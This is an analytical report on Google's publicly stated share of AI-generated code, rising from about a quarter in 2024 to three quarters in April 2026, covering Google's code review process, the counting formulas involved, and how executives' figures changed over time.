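# Google's reported share of AI-generated code, from 25% in 2024 to 75% in 2026

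## How code is written at Google and how an AI share can be counted

Large technology companies have begun to publish an AI-generated share, the percentage of their new code that they attribute to artificial intelligence. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reported that Google's share rose from about a quarter in 2024 to three quarters in April 2026. Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, wrote that AI generates this code and engineers approve it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) opens a discussion of how organizations control what AI writes with this statement. Google has not published a definition of the 75%. The meaning of such a number depends on how code gets into Google's products and on what the person counting chooses to include.

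### How a change enters the code base

Most of Google's programmers work in a single repository, a store of files and their past versions, which holds the vast majority of the company's software. Google engineers described it in a 2016 article, *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*. In January 2015 it held about two billion lines of code in nine million source files, and more than 25,000 developers shared it. The Android and Chrome teams kept their code elsewhere, so "Google's code" could be defined with or without theirs.

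Each engineer edits code in a workspace rather than in the shared copy. The workspace looks like the whole repository but stores only the files the engineer has modified. The engineer groups edits that should go in together into a change, which Google calls a changelist, and uploads a snapshot of it to Critique, the company's code review tool. *Critique*, a chapter by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs in Google's book on software engineering, describes the review process. The upload triggers automatic analyzers, which flag problems such as style violations. When the engineer requests a review, a heavier set of checks runs, usually including the project's tests, and a failure blocks the change. Reviewers comment on particular lines and the engineer revises the change, sometimes over several rounds. The engineer can submit the change once a reviewer has marked it "looks good to me" (LGTM), it has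 the necessary approvals and no comment remains open. The checks then run once more.

From that moment other developers can see and use the new code, because nearly all of them work on the latest version. Google's systems rebuild and retest whatever depends on the new code. If a change breaks many builds, an automatic system undoes it. Engineers can also order a rollback, which is a new change that reverses the old one.

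Google's chapter on code review recommends limiting each change to about 200 lines. About 35% of changes at Google touch a single file, according to *Modern Code Review*, a case study that used logs of 9 million reviewed changes. Larger jobs have to be split up, and a tool called Rosie does this for sweeping edits, such as replacing an outdated function everywhere it occurs. Rosie splits the edit by directory, tests each piece separately, sends the pieces to reviewers and submits those that pass. Engineers have used such tools for migrations, in which they rewrite existing code to use a new library, framework, data type or processor without changing what the code does.

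Automated systems were submitting code at Google well before language models could write any. On a typical workday in early 2015, people submitted 16,000 changes and automated systems submitted 24,000, or 60% of the total.

### Completion, chat and agents

A code completion tool suggests the next words or lines while the engineer types, and the engineer accepts the suggestion with a keystroke or ignores it. The engineer still decides what to write and in what order, a line or two at a time, though Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024) noted in *AI in software engineering at Google* that the author of the code "increasingly becomes a reviewer" of suggestions. Completion is the easiest kind of assistance to measure because the editor can log which characters came from the model and which from the keyboard.

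An engineer asks a chat assistant in ordinary language for an explanation, a function or an edit, then copies the answer, adapts it or discards it. Much of this use leaves no AI-generated text in the code. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions*, from Google's research programme on software delivery, draws on 1,110 free-text answers that Google engineers gave in the third quarter of 2025. Most of the feedback concerned generating code, looking for information, reviewing code and testing. If an engineer asks a model why a test fails and then types the repair by hand, the model has helped, but a character count would include the whole repair as the engineer's work. Text copied from a chat window can also be missed, because it can look like any other paste in an editor's log.

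Coding agents change the engineer's role much more. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes an agent as a language model that works in a loop, reading and writing files, running commands and tests, and checking the results until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. The engineer sets the task and judges the finished change, but may never see the code being written. Betz and Shah (2026) explain in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that Google Cloud's security staff use a chain of such agents to repair vulnerabilities. One agent reproduces the crash in an isolated environment, another traces the path through the code that leads to it, a third writes a fix, and a fourth recompiles the program and runs its tests. Only fixes that pass all these steps reach a human reviewer.

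In an agentic workflow, engineers normally assign tasks to agents and review the results. Balahan and Seroter (2026) write in *Why Go is an Ideal Language for AI-Assisted Software Engineering* that engineers still have to read, clean up and verify the generated code, and design the system around it. The cleanup makes authorship hard to assign. If an agent drafts 400 lines and an engineer rewrites 100 of them, a company might credit the agent with 300 lines, 400 lines, or the whole change.

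### Unit, numerator and denominator

The term "new code" does not define the numerator or denominator of the AI share, or the unit for measuring them.

An AI share can naturally be counted in characters, lines or changes, and the results differ because AI-written changes tend to be larger. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that commits, the open-source counterpart of submitted changes, added a median of 52 lines when they came from one agent, OpenHands, and 28 when they came from humans. If every commit had the median size and OpenHands made half of them, its share would be 50% by commits and 65% (52/80) by lines. *Agentic Much?* (2026) also found that AI-assisted commits on GitHub, the main public host for open-source projects, added more lines in more files than human commits and were almost twice as likely to fall in the largest size class.

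The numerator could be all the code a model suggested, the code engineers accepted, or the code that survived into the code base, and these amounts differ widely. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, and traced each submitted line to a human or an agent. Agents wrote 55.3% of the committed lines, but only 59.4% of the code they produced was committed. Agents rewrote some of the other code, and people overwrote or deleted the rest. If all the human-written lines had been committed, agents' share of the code produced would have been roughly 68%. These developers were early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, so the percentages can't be applied to Google, but the difference between produced and surviving code surely exists there too.

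Roo Code's *Over Half of Google's Production Code Is Now AI-Generated* (2026), a blog post from a company that offers a coding agent, quotes Paige Bailey of Google as saying that AI generates over half of the code that engineers check in each week, that passes review and that nobody rolls back. This numerator is stricter than a count of accepted suggestions, but it still needs a cut-off date because engineers can roll back code a month after submitting it. The post doesn't explain how the share was measured.

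The AI share also depends on what the denominator includes. Google's formula for completion, as Chandra and Tabachnyk state it, divides accepted characters by typed plus accepted characters, so it leaves out pasted text. The 2016 article on the repository reports that engineers changed about 15 million lines a week in 2014, but a footnote says this figure excludes commits by automated systems, release branches, data files, generated files, and imported open-source code. All of these are "new code" in some sense. Including them would make the denominator much bigger and would require deciding whether to count changes made by a 2014 script as human or machine work.

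Companies' figures may also measure different things. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in April 2025 that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's projects. Read literally, that is a share of all the code in those projects, whereas Google's figure is a share of new code. A project with a lot of old human-written code could have a low share by Nadella's measure even if AI wrote every line added this year.

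### An invented example

In this invented example, a company's engineers type 3,000 characters of code in one week, accept 3,000 that a completion tool suggests, and paste 2,000 from older code. They also submit 2,000 characters that agents wrote. The next week they do the same, except that one engineer also has an agent carry out a migration of 10,000 characters.

| Invented data | First week | Second week |
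|---|---:|---:|
| Typed | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Accepted from completion | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Pasted | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Written by agents | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| All text | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| AI share, completion only | 3,000/6,000 = 50% | 3,000/6,000 = 50% |
| AI share, all text | 5,000/10,000 = 50% | 15,000/20,000 = 75% |

In the first week the two methods agree by coincidence, which is a problem because a company could switch from one to the other without anyone outside noticing. In the second week the completion formula doesn't count the migration, while the broader count includes it and rises to 75%, though people wrote exactly as much as before.

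Other defensible choices give different results for the first week. Leaving out pastes but including agents gives a share of 5,000/8,000, or 62.5%. If half the pasted text turns out to have come from a chat assistant, the share is 6,000/10,000, or 60%. Counting by number of changes gives even more erratic results. Suppose the engineers' text went in as eight changes and the agents' as two, for a share of 20%. If the migration is then added as one change, the share becomes 3/11, about 27%. If a tool like Rosie splits the same migration code into 50 small changes, the share becomes 52/60, about 87%.

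If *A* is the amount of AI-written text and *H* is the amount of all other text, the AI share is *s* = *A*/(*A* + *H*), so *A*/*H* = *s*/(1 − *s*). This ratio is 1 when the share is 50% and 3 when it is 75%, so AI-written text triples relative to everything else between those two points. That can happen because agents produce three times as much while people write the same amount, as in the example, or because total output stays level and people write half as much. The percentage alone does not distinguish these two cases, which are very different for a company.

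### What "approved by engineers" guarantees

Google's published rules require three kinds of approval for almost every code change. Another engineer must find the code correct and comprehensible, which Google calls an LGTM. An owner of the directory must agree that the code belongs there. Someone with "readability", Google's internal qualification in a programming language, must find that the code follows the language's style and good practice. Authors can give the second and third approvals themselves if they are qualified, and most reviews involve a single reviewer, so the only guaranteed check by someone else is one engineer's LGTM. Sadowski and colleagues describe the purpose of review as ensuring that "at least two pairs of eyes" have viewed every change.

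Some changes to documentation and configuration may skip code review, and in an emergency an author can submit a change first and have it reviewed afterwards. A reviewer can also give an LGTM with comments outstanding and never check whether the author addressed them. Google calls code review "neither a panacea nor the only check", and also relies on tests and analyzers. By September 2026 these checks included AI agents. *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* (Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan, 2026) reports that the agents scan every code change Google deploys on its infrastructure and stop hundreds of vulnerabilities a month.

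The book's chapters predate coding agents, and the requirement that two people see each change assumes a human author. If the engineer who assigned the task counts as the author of an agent's change, a second engineer still has to look at it. If the agent counts as the author, one engineer may be the only person who looks at it. Pichai's phrase fits both arrangements. The book does cover changes made by older automatic tools. Low-risk ones go to designated reviewers with approval rights over the whole code base, who should limit their comments because the process that generates the changes has already been reviewed. Reviewing the process makes sense for a find-and-replace tool, which does the same thing everywhere, but it is less useful for a language model, which can get one file right and the next one wrong.

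An approval also does not show how carefully anyone read the code. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) wrote that a stream of small requests led developers on her team in Google's Office of the CTO to click "Approve" by reflex. One of her changes was so large that no single reviewer could understand all of it. Her account covers only one team, whose remedies included making approvals conditional on passing tests.

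Broader evidence comes from open-source projects. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, the open-source equivalent of changes sent for review. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Line-by-line comments fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone. Yu and colleagues lean towards habit as the explanation. However, they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the period, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

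Comprehension may be the weaker point. Google's chapter on code review ranks it above catching errors among the benefits of review, because other engineers will have to read and maintain the code for years. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reported on an industry survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) wanted clear ownership and a record of where the code came from before they approved an AI-written pull request. A reviewer can ask a colleague about a change even a year later, but *Agentic process evidence* points out that there is no one to ask about an agent's change once its session ends.

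## October 2024: "more than a quarter of all new code"

On Alphabet's third-quarter earnings call on 29 October 2024, Pichai (2024) said that "more than a quarter of all new code" at Google was "generated by AI, then reviewed and accepted by engineers", according to Google's transcript. He also said that AI was "boosting productivity and efficiency" in coding and helping engineers "do more and move faster". He made these remarks at the end of a passage on reorganizing the company for speed. He did not say whether the quarter was measured in characters, lines or changes, over what period Google had counted, or which tools had written the code.

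The cost of AI came up repeatedly on the same call. Alphabet had made about $13 billion in capital investments that quarter, mostly in servers, data centers and networking. In the transcript, Alphabet's *2024 Q3 Earnings Call* (2024), the new finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, lists using AI to streamline operations among the company's efforts to "re-engineer our cost structure", alongside controlling headcount and office space. The first six analysts to speak asked about search, chips, self-driving cars, YouTube, antitrust and the company's organization, but none asked how Google had counted the code.

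The press mostly took the number at face value. McKenna (2024), in *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*, presented it as an answer to critics who said that technology companies were spending heavily on AI without reporting tangible gains. Alphabet's shares rose about 6% the next morning, but the company had also reported 35% growth in cloud revenue and beaten profit forecasts, so the code figure may have had little to do with it. Engadget's *Google CEO says a quarter of the company's new code is already AI generated* described an "absolutely mammoth impact" on software development and referred to algorithms performing "complex coding tasks", which Pichai had not mentioned. *The Pulse #113*, from the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, focused more on the second half of Pichai's sentence, about human review. Google runs extensive automated tests on its software,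 but it still would not ship AI-generated code that no human had reviewed.

### The 2022 completion study

Google's researchers had by then been publishing figures for AI's share of code for two years, mainly for code completion. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) reported the first. The study compared more than 10,000 Google developers, who used a new completion tool for three months in eight programming languages, with a control group. Developers who saw single-line suggestions had a 6% shorter "coding iteration time", the time between builds and tests.

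The evidence for this effect is moderate. Tabachnyk and Nikolov reported it at a 90% confidence level, looser than the customary 95%, and did not explain how Google assigned developers to the two groups. Six weeks after publication, they withdrew a separate finding that the tool reduced switching between tasks, because they could not confirm it with statistical significance.

Single-line suggestions from Google's tool supplied only 2.6% of new characters, and multi-line suggestions, available to about half as many developers, supplied another 0.6%. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reported that a completion tool at Meta had written 8% of changed code, and noted that this was higher than Google's 3%. But Meta excluded large pastes from its count of typed characters, and the 2022 article on Google's tool does not specify how Google treated pastes, so the two percentages may not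 be comparable.

### How a suggestion reached the engineer

In the 2022 version, the editor sent the model the code around the cursor, about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The model had only about 0.5 billion parameters, which kept it fast and cheap to run. Google trained the model on the company's own repository by hiding the rest of a line and some of the lines after it for the model to fill in.

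The editor also queried a semantic engine, a rule-based program that analyzes the structure of the code much as a compiler does. The engine could propose only the next word or symbol. The system moved any of these proposals that the model had also predicted to the top of the engineer's list. The engine also filtered the model's longer suggestions, checking that the things they referred to existed, that each function received the right number of arguments, and that the data types matched. In the language Go, about 8% of suggestions would not have compiled, and the filter caught 80% of those. Over the first six weeks, the acceptance rate for single-line suggestions grew 1.9-fold in languages with the filter and 1.3-fold in languages without it. Tabachnyk and Nikolov presumed that engineers trusted the filtered suggestions more.

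Later versions used larger models and chose their context more carefully. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that could send the model about 8,000 tokens and limited its answer to 128. The system filled the input first with the engineer's latest edits in all open files, then with passages from those files that shared words with the code near the cursor. Each passage came with the header of the function or class around it to show where it belonged. Google tested this selection for two weeks on two randomly assigned groups of more than 2,500 engineers each. The AI share rose by a relative 11%, even though the longer input made the typical response 46% slower and engineers saw fewer suggestions.

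A change to the caching, which stores answers for reuse, had a larger effect. Suppose an engineer types "B" and the model suggests "Build()". If the engineer then types "u", the new system offers the rest of the same word instead of querying the model again, which might have suggested "Bundle()". Suggestions became faster and steadier, and the AI share rose by 41% in relative terms. The share can therefore rise substantially even if the model doesn't improve.

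In the last step, the engineer accepts or rejects the AI's suggestion. The suggestion appears in light-grey text as the engineer types in Google's internal editor, according to *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomized trial of the company's AI tools. Accepting it turns it into ordinary code. When Google calculates the acceptance rate, it ignores rejected suggestions that were on screen for less than 750 milliseconds, since the engineer may not have had time to read them.

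### The June 2024 formula

By June 2024, Chandra and Tabachnyk could report that completion supplied 50% of code characters and that engineers accepted 37% of suggestions. With *A* for accepted characters and *T* for typed ones, their formula is

*s* = *A* / (*A* + *T*).

The formula leaves out pastes, and it counts accepted text even if the engineer deletes it a minute later. Chandra and Tabachnyk called the percentage of characters written by AI "a rough measure of impact". They wrote that the tool was "assisting in the completion" of half the characters, a more modest description than Pichai's "generated by AI".

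Some of the rise from 3% to 50% in two years could come from a change in the denominator, since the 2022 article does not define "new code". The amount of text engineers accepted per suggestion is a safer comparison, and it shows that completion became several times more useful as a source of text. In 2022 engineers accepted 25% of single-line suggestions and gained 21 characters each time, or about 5 characters per suggestion shown. In March 2025 they accepted 45% of suggestions of any length and gained 62 characters each time, or about 28 per suggestion shown.

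The AI share of new code doesn't show whether engineers became more productive. Tabachnyk and colleagues call the AI share and the acceptance rate "proxy" metrics and say that real changes in productivity are harder to measure. The 6% saving of 2022 was for a tool that wrote about 3% of the code, and nobody can extrapolate from it to a tool that writes a quarter or a half.

### Half of the characters, a quarter of the code

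The June article and the October statement seem to conflict, because completion alone supplied half of the characters in June, yet four months later Pichai credited AI of every kind with "more than a quarter" of the code. Half is also more than a quarter, but a chief executive promoting AI to investors would hardly choose the smaller number if both measured the same thing. The tool had not got worse either. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) reported in January 2025 that completion now supplied 67% of characters under the June formula, with an acceptance rate of 38%.

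Pasted text is the most likely explanation. For the same four weeks of March 2025, Tabachnyk and colleagues give the AI share as 70.6% without pastes in the denominator and 28.7% with them. The second figure includes pastes of under 1,000 characters but not pastes of whole files. If *A*, *T* and *P* are the numbers of characters accepted from AI suggestions, typed and pasted, then *A*/(*A* + *T*) = 0.706 and *A*/(*A* + *T* + *P*) = 0.287. Of every 100 characters, therefore, about 29 came from accepted suggestions, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting, which is about five pasted characters for each one typed. *Smart Paste* (Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues, 2025), an article on Google's tool for adjusting pasted code, reports a similar ratio, with developers at the company pasting code four times more often than they type it.

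Google has not published the amount of pasting in 2024, but the proportions from March 2025 allow a rough estimate. The table gives two estimates, one assuming that pastes were always 59% of the text, and the other assuming that engineers always pasted five characters for each one they typed.

| Published | AI share without pastes | With pastes at 59% of text | With five pasted characters per typed one |
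|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June 2024 | 50% | about 20% | about 14% |
| January 2025 | 67% | about 27% | about 25% |
| March 2025 (period measured) | 70.6% | 28.7% (measured) | 28.7% (measured) |

If completion's share had already reached about 67% by the time of the call, counting pastes would lower it to almost exactly the figure Pichai gave. If it was still at 50%, counting pastes would lower it below his figure, and other AI tools would have had to make up the difference. The first case seems more likely, because the 67% figure came out less than three months after the call and the share had been rising. Which count Pichai used is still a guess.

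Other differences in counting could have contributed. "All new code at Google" may include much more than what engineers write in the company's internal editor, such as code written in other editors or changes made by scripts. If Google counted such code in the total but did not credit it to AI, the share would fall. Counting code from agents or chat assistants as well as from completion would raise the share.

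Pichai may also have meant submitted code, whereas the June formula counts characters when engineers accept them. Engineers rewrite some of what they accept, so the AI-generated share of submitted code should be lower. But this alone can't explain much of the gap, because to get from 50% to 25%, engineers would have had to delete two thirds of the characters they accepted while keeping everything they typed. At Google, Nikolov and colleagues measured how much of the model's code survived in migrations by comparing its first draft of each change with the submitted version, character by character, but they do not report such a figure for completion.

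Pichai described the number differently six months later, recalling in Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025) that he had said "25% of code that's checked in involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions". Taken literally, this could mean that a whole change counts if it contains one accepted suggestion. But the tool supplied at least half of the characters engineers did not paste, so such a count should have been far above 25%, unless a small group of engineers accepted most of the suggestions. The wording may be loose, since Pichai was answering an analyst's question and introduced the number with "I think". Still, it suggests that the October figure mainly reflected accepted suggestions, which fits the explanation from pasting. Google has not reconciled the October figure with its researchers' figures, or said what denominator Pichai used.

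## April 2025 to February 2026: from "well over 30%" to "about 50%"

Between April 2025 and February 2026, Google gave five more figures for the share of its code generated with AI, and its wording kept changing. Pichai gave the first on Alphabet's earnings call of 24 April 2025, after an analyst asked where the company used generative AI most internally and whether it was supplementing the workforce. According to Alphabet's transcript, he restated the October figure as the share of code that involved accepted AI suggestions and added, "That number is well over 30% now". He considered Google's work on "early agentic workflows" more important.

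Journalists turned his remark into several different statistics. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) reported that more than 30% of employees were accepting AI-suggested code. Digital Watch's *Google boosts AI in coding and cloud growth* (2025) reported that developers were using AI suggestions in nearly one of three code changes, and that AI had helped to write more than 30% of all code. 9to5Google's *Google issues company-wide AI coding guidance to software engineers* described the same 30% as code "generated by AI". These quantities can differ widely. If every engineer at a company accepted one short suggestion a day, the share of engineers accepting suggestions would be 100%, but the share of code written by AI might be 2%.

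The "well over 30%" figure fits Google's own research best if it is a share of text. Code completion alone had supplied 28.7% of characters in March 2025, counting most pastes, and a few weeks of growth, or some code from chat assistants and agents, could account for the difference. The figure fits badly as a share of employees, because it would be surprising if only a third of them had accepted that much text.

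### The 10% gain in engineering velocity

In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Pichai how worried programmers should be about losing their jobs. Pichai replied that 30% of Google's code "now uses AI-generated suggestions or whatever it is", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*. He said "the most important metric" was how much AI had increased engineering velocity, Google's term for how much its engineers get done in a given time. Google estimated the increase at 10%. Fridman, who felt about five times as productive in his own programming, expected that figure to rise soon. Pichai answered that 10% was already "massive" for an organization with tens of thousands of engineers, and that productivity and the percentage of code written by AI were "two different things".

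Pichai said that velocity was tough to measure and that Google tried to do so rigorously, but he did not say what counted as output, which year was the baseline, or how Google estimated what its engineers would have done without AI. That estimate is hard to make because, once most engineers have the tools, there is no obvious comparison group. A company can compare heavy users with light ones, but the heavy users may have been faster to begin with. People outside Google therefore cannot check the 10% estimate. Its modest size makes it slightly more credible, since Pichai had an incentive to quote a bigger number if he had one.

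In August, Jen Fitzpatrick, a senior vice president, repeated both numbers in a post on Google's blog, *14 ways Googlers use AI to work smarter* (Fitzpatrick, 2025). She wrote that AI "helps generate 30% of new code" and credited the 10% to AI's help with the whole development process, including code review, testing and migrations. So some of the 10% came from uses of AI that may add no text to the code base, not just from generated code.

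A simple calculation shows how a large share of code can go with a small gain in velocity. Suppose that writing code takes up a fraction *f* of an engineer's working time, that AI writes a share *s* of the code, and that this share costs the engineer no time. The same work then takes 1 − *sf* as long as before, so velocity rises by

1/(1 − *sf*) − 1.

With *s* = 0.3, a gain of 10% requires *f* to be about 0.3, so the two figures are consistent if engineers spend about 30% of their time writing code and the AI's part takes them no time. But engineers have to check the AI's code, and if that takes half as long as writing it would have, *f* has to be about 0.6. The formula also assumes that AI takes over code of average difficulty. If it mostly writes the easy parts, it saves less time than the formula predicts.

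Google's earlier research also suggests that productivity gains do not grow in proportion to the share of AI-generated code. In 2022, a 6% saving in coding iteration time came with a share of about 3%. By 2025 the share was ten times as large and the reported gain was 10%. The comparison is loose because the first gain covers a single stage of coding and the second covers the output of the whole engineering organization. But it does not support the idea that a company with 30% AI-written code gets 30% more done.

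### The tools of 2025

Google's engineers used AI inside the company's own software. In the conference talk *Software engineering with GenAI*, Orosz (2025) listed three tools that included it. Cider, the code editor, had code completion and a chat assistant. Critique, the review tool, offered AI comments on changes. In Code Search, which engineers use to navigate the repository, they could ask a language model about the code. Cider began as a web-based editor, and by 2025 it also had a version built on Microsoft's VS Code.

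News reports used the name Cider differently. Slashdot's *Google Execs Say Employees Have To 'Be More AI-Savvy'* described a July staff meeting at which an executive called Cider a new AI coding tool, introduced in May, that 50% of users turned to every week. The editor was older than that, so the May launch was probably a set of AI functions inside it. It is unclear whether "users" meant all of Google's engineers or only those who had tried the tool.

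Google pressed its engineers to use these tools. dev.ua's *Google encourages its engineers to use AI for coding*, citing Business Insider, reported that Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering, urged them in a June email to use AI more when coding. Google was also rewriting its job descriptions for engineers to mention using AI to solve technical problems. According to 9to5Google, every software engineer at Google received a long guide to coding with AI on 30 June, written by fellow engineers, with the expectation that everyone would use AI to be more productive.

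The rules required engineers to use in-house models for coding. *Google Mandates Use of Internal AI Models for Coding Tasks* (Sharma, 2025) named "Gemini for Google", formerly called Goose, as one of the approved tools. The restriction probably made the AI share easier to count, because nearly all AI-written text would pass through software that Google could log. But the pressure to use AI makes the share harder to interpret. Engineers who know their employer expects them to use AI may accept suggestions they would once have ignored, so the share can rise even if the model hasn't become more useful.

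On the July 2025 earnings call, analyst Brian Nowak asked for an update on the company's internal efficiency statistics. Pichai gave no percentage but said, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q2 earnings transcript* (2025), that Google was "now beginning to roll out agentic coding journeys" for its software engineers. He said usage had grown, particularly over the previous few weeks, and that the same tools had caused a lot of friction a few months earlier.

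He had just explained that agents are difficult in general because they chain many steps together, so delays and costs add up and every step has to be reliable. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a 30-step task only 55% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 86% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, since real coding agents can run tests and correct some of their errors, but they show how a small improvement in a model can make an annoying agent usable.

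The models improved during this period. In April Pichai credited "newer models" with making agentic workflows possible, and in July he said Google had built its Gemini 2.5 series, especially the Pro version, largely with agents in mind. Gemini 3 followed late in the year and powered Antigravity, a development platform in which agents plan and carry out software tasks. Antigravity had more than 1.5 million weekly users by February 2026. Pichai presented it to investors as a product and did not say how much of Google's own code came from it.

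### "Nearly half", then "about 50%"

The next two figures came from Ashkenazi, the finance chief, both times in answer to a question about costs. On 29 October 2025 the analyst Doug Anmuth asked where Alphabet could save money to absorb its growing spending on infrastructure. Ashkenazi mentioned slower growth in headcount, the use of office space and more efficient data centers. She then gave coding as an example of productivity, saying that "nearly half of all code" was now "generated by AI" (Alphabet, *2025 Q3 Earnings Call*, 2025). She must have meant new code, since much of Google's code is older than the tools.

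On 4 February 2026 another analyst, Eric Sheridan, asked how Alphabet would keep finding efficiencies to fund its investments. Ashkenazi replied that "about 50% of our codes are written by agents, coding agents" and that Google's engineers then reviewed the code, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026).

| Date | Speaker | Words | What is counted | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
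| 24 April 2025 | Pichai | "well over 30%" | Checked-in code that "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" | The engineer who accepts the suggestion; no mention of review |
| June 2025 | Pichai | "30% of code now uses AI-generated suggestions or whatever it is" | Code that uses suggestions | Not mentioned |
| 18 August 2025 | Fitzpatrick | "AI helps generate 30% of new code" | New code that AI helped to generate | Engineers review and approve |
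| 29 October 2025 | Ashkenazi | "nearly half of all code generated by AI" | Code generated by AI of any kind | Not mentioned |
| 4 February 2026 | Ashkenazi | "About 50% of our codes are written by agents, coding agents" | Code written by agents | Engineers review |

Read literally, these statements describe three different things. Until June, Pichai described code in which an engineer had accepted a suggestion, so a person was still writing it with help. The October statement described code "generated by AI", and the February one described code written by agents. Fitzpatrick's "helps generate" falls somewhere in between. A line that an engineer began and a completion tool finished would count under the April wording and perhaps the October wording, but not the February wording.

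The figures can arguably still be treated as one series. Ashkenazi introduced both of hers by referring to what Pichai had said on earlier calls, as if she were updating his number. She was also answering live questions, and a finance chief may well say "coding agents" when she means AI tools in general. Companies do combine agents and other AI tools in one figure. Windsurf, a startup that sells an AI code editor, included both its agent and its completion tool in its figure of about 95% for its own code, as Orosz showed in the same talk.

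How much code agents were writing by February depends on whether the 50% covers agents alone or all AI tools. Suppose that completion still supplied 28.7% of the text agents did not write, as in March 2025. If agents alone wrote 50% of the code, AI's total share was already about 64%. If 50% was the total for all AI tools, agents wrote only about 30%. These numbers are rough, because engineers who hand work to agents probably also type and paste less. The 30% estimate seems more likely, since Google had only begun to roll agents out to its engineers the previous summer and Ashkenazi had given a figure close to 50% for all AI in October.

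The timing is odd too. The published share stood at around 30% from April to August, jumped to nearly half within ten weeks, and then hardly moved for the next fourteen weeks. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the share at 50% the previous fall and 75% by April 2026. Going from 30% to 50% means the ratio of AI-written code to all other code more than doubled, from 0.43 to 1. This may have happened between mid-August and late October, as agents spread through the company, but progress would then have stalled over the winter, even though Gemini 3 came out during that period and one would expect the share to have grown.

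More likely, Google's executives were repeating old numbers. Fitzpatrick's 30% in August was probably out of date, because it was no higher than Pichai's figure in April even though engineers had more and better tools by then. If the true share rose from about 33% in April to 48% in October, it gained roughly 2.4 points a month, and at that pace it would have reached about 56% in February. Ashkenazi may have reused the autumn figure. Google may also have changed what it counted. If October's number covered all AI tools and February's covered only agents, the change could have hidden some growth. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so neither the autumn jump nor the winter plateau is good evidence of how fast Google's engineers were changing the way they worked.

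### What the February figure was meant to support

In April 2025 Alphabet expected to make $75 billion of capital investments that year, and by July it had raised the estimate to $85 billion. Around then, Pichai told employees that "we have to be frugal with our resources", NDTV reported. Alphabet ultimately spent $91.4 billion in 2025. For 2026 it planned to spend about twice as much, $175 to $185 billion, mostly on computing capacity.

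In February, Ashkenazi argued that any money the company could free up internally would help pay for this. Coding was one example, and agents that helped her finance team reconcile invoices were another. She said that AI "helps our engineers do more, move faster with the current footprint". Pichai had said almost exactly the first half of that in October 2024, but "with the current footprint" was new. Computer Weekly's *Half of Google’s software development now AI-generated* took her answer to suggest that Alphabet did not need to expand its software developer workforce.

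That reading is plausible but goes further than what she said. On the same call, Ashkenazi said Alphabet would continue hiring in AI and Cloud, both of which employ many engineers. Pichai had told Fridman in June that Google planned to hire more engineers the following year because AI was expanding what they could build. Slower headcount growth would be consistent with all of these statements, but a freeze on engineers would not.

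Ashkenazi also did not put a value on the savings. As a hypothetical example, if Google had 50,000 engineers who each cost $400,000 a year, a 10% gain in velocity would be worth $2 billion a year. The planned increase in capital spending was more than $80 billion. Even annual depreciation, which spreads the cost of such investments over time, had risen by nearly $6 billion in 2025. The velocity gain may have grown since June. With *f* at 0.3, the formula above gives a gain of about 18% for an AI share of 50%, which would be worth $3.6 billion a year in this example. But Ashkenazi gave no new estimate of velocity in October or February.

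If engineers get more done and Google hires fewer people than it otherwise would, it saves on salaries and can spend the difference on data centers. If it instead keeps as many engineers and builds more software, as Pichai described in June, it may bring in more revenue later but frees no money in the meantime.

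## April 2026: 75% of new code and the move to coding agents

On 22 April 2026, Pichai wrote in a post on Google's blog, *Cloud Next '26: Momentum and innovation at Google scale*, that 75% of all new code at Google was AI-generated and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn, as IT Brief UK reported. On stage the same day at Google Cloud's conference for business customers in Las Vegas, he said "nearly 75%", according to the transcript *Google Cloud Next '26 Opening Keynote [ASL]* (2026).

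The word "nearly" suggests that Google rounded the post's 75% up, but it makes little difference to the arithmetic. At 73%, AI writes 2.7 times as much new code as all other sources combined, and at 75% it writes three times as much. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had opened the keynote with an unrelated figure, saying that nearly 75% of his division's customers used its AI products.

Pichai dated the 50% figure to the autumn, although Ashkenazi had given "about 50%" as the current figure in February. This makes it more likely that she was repeating an old number. The share took 25 weeks to rise from about half to three quarters if she was, or 11 weeks if her figure was current.

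Pichai gave the 25% figure to investors in 2024, but he gave the 75% figure to potential buyers of Google's agents. He presented the code as an example of Google being "customer zero" for its own technology, along with a marketing team that adapted its campaigns 70% faster and a security team that cut the time to deal with threats by more than 90%. A few minutes later he announced a platform on which companies can build and manage their own agents.

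### From suggestions to assignments

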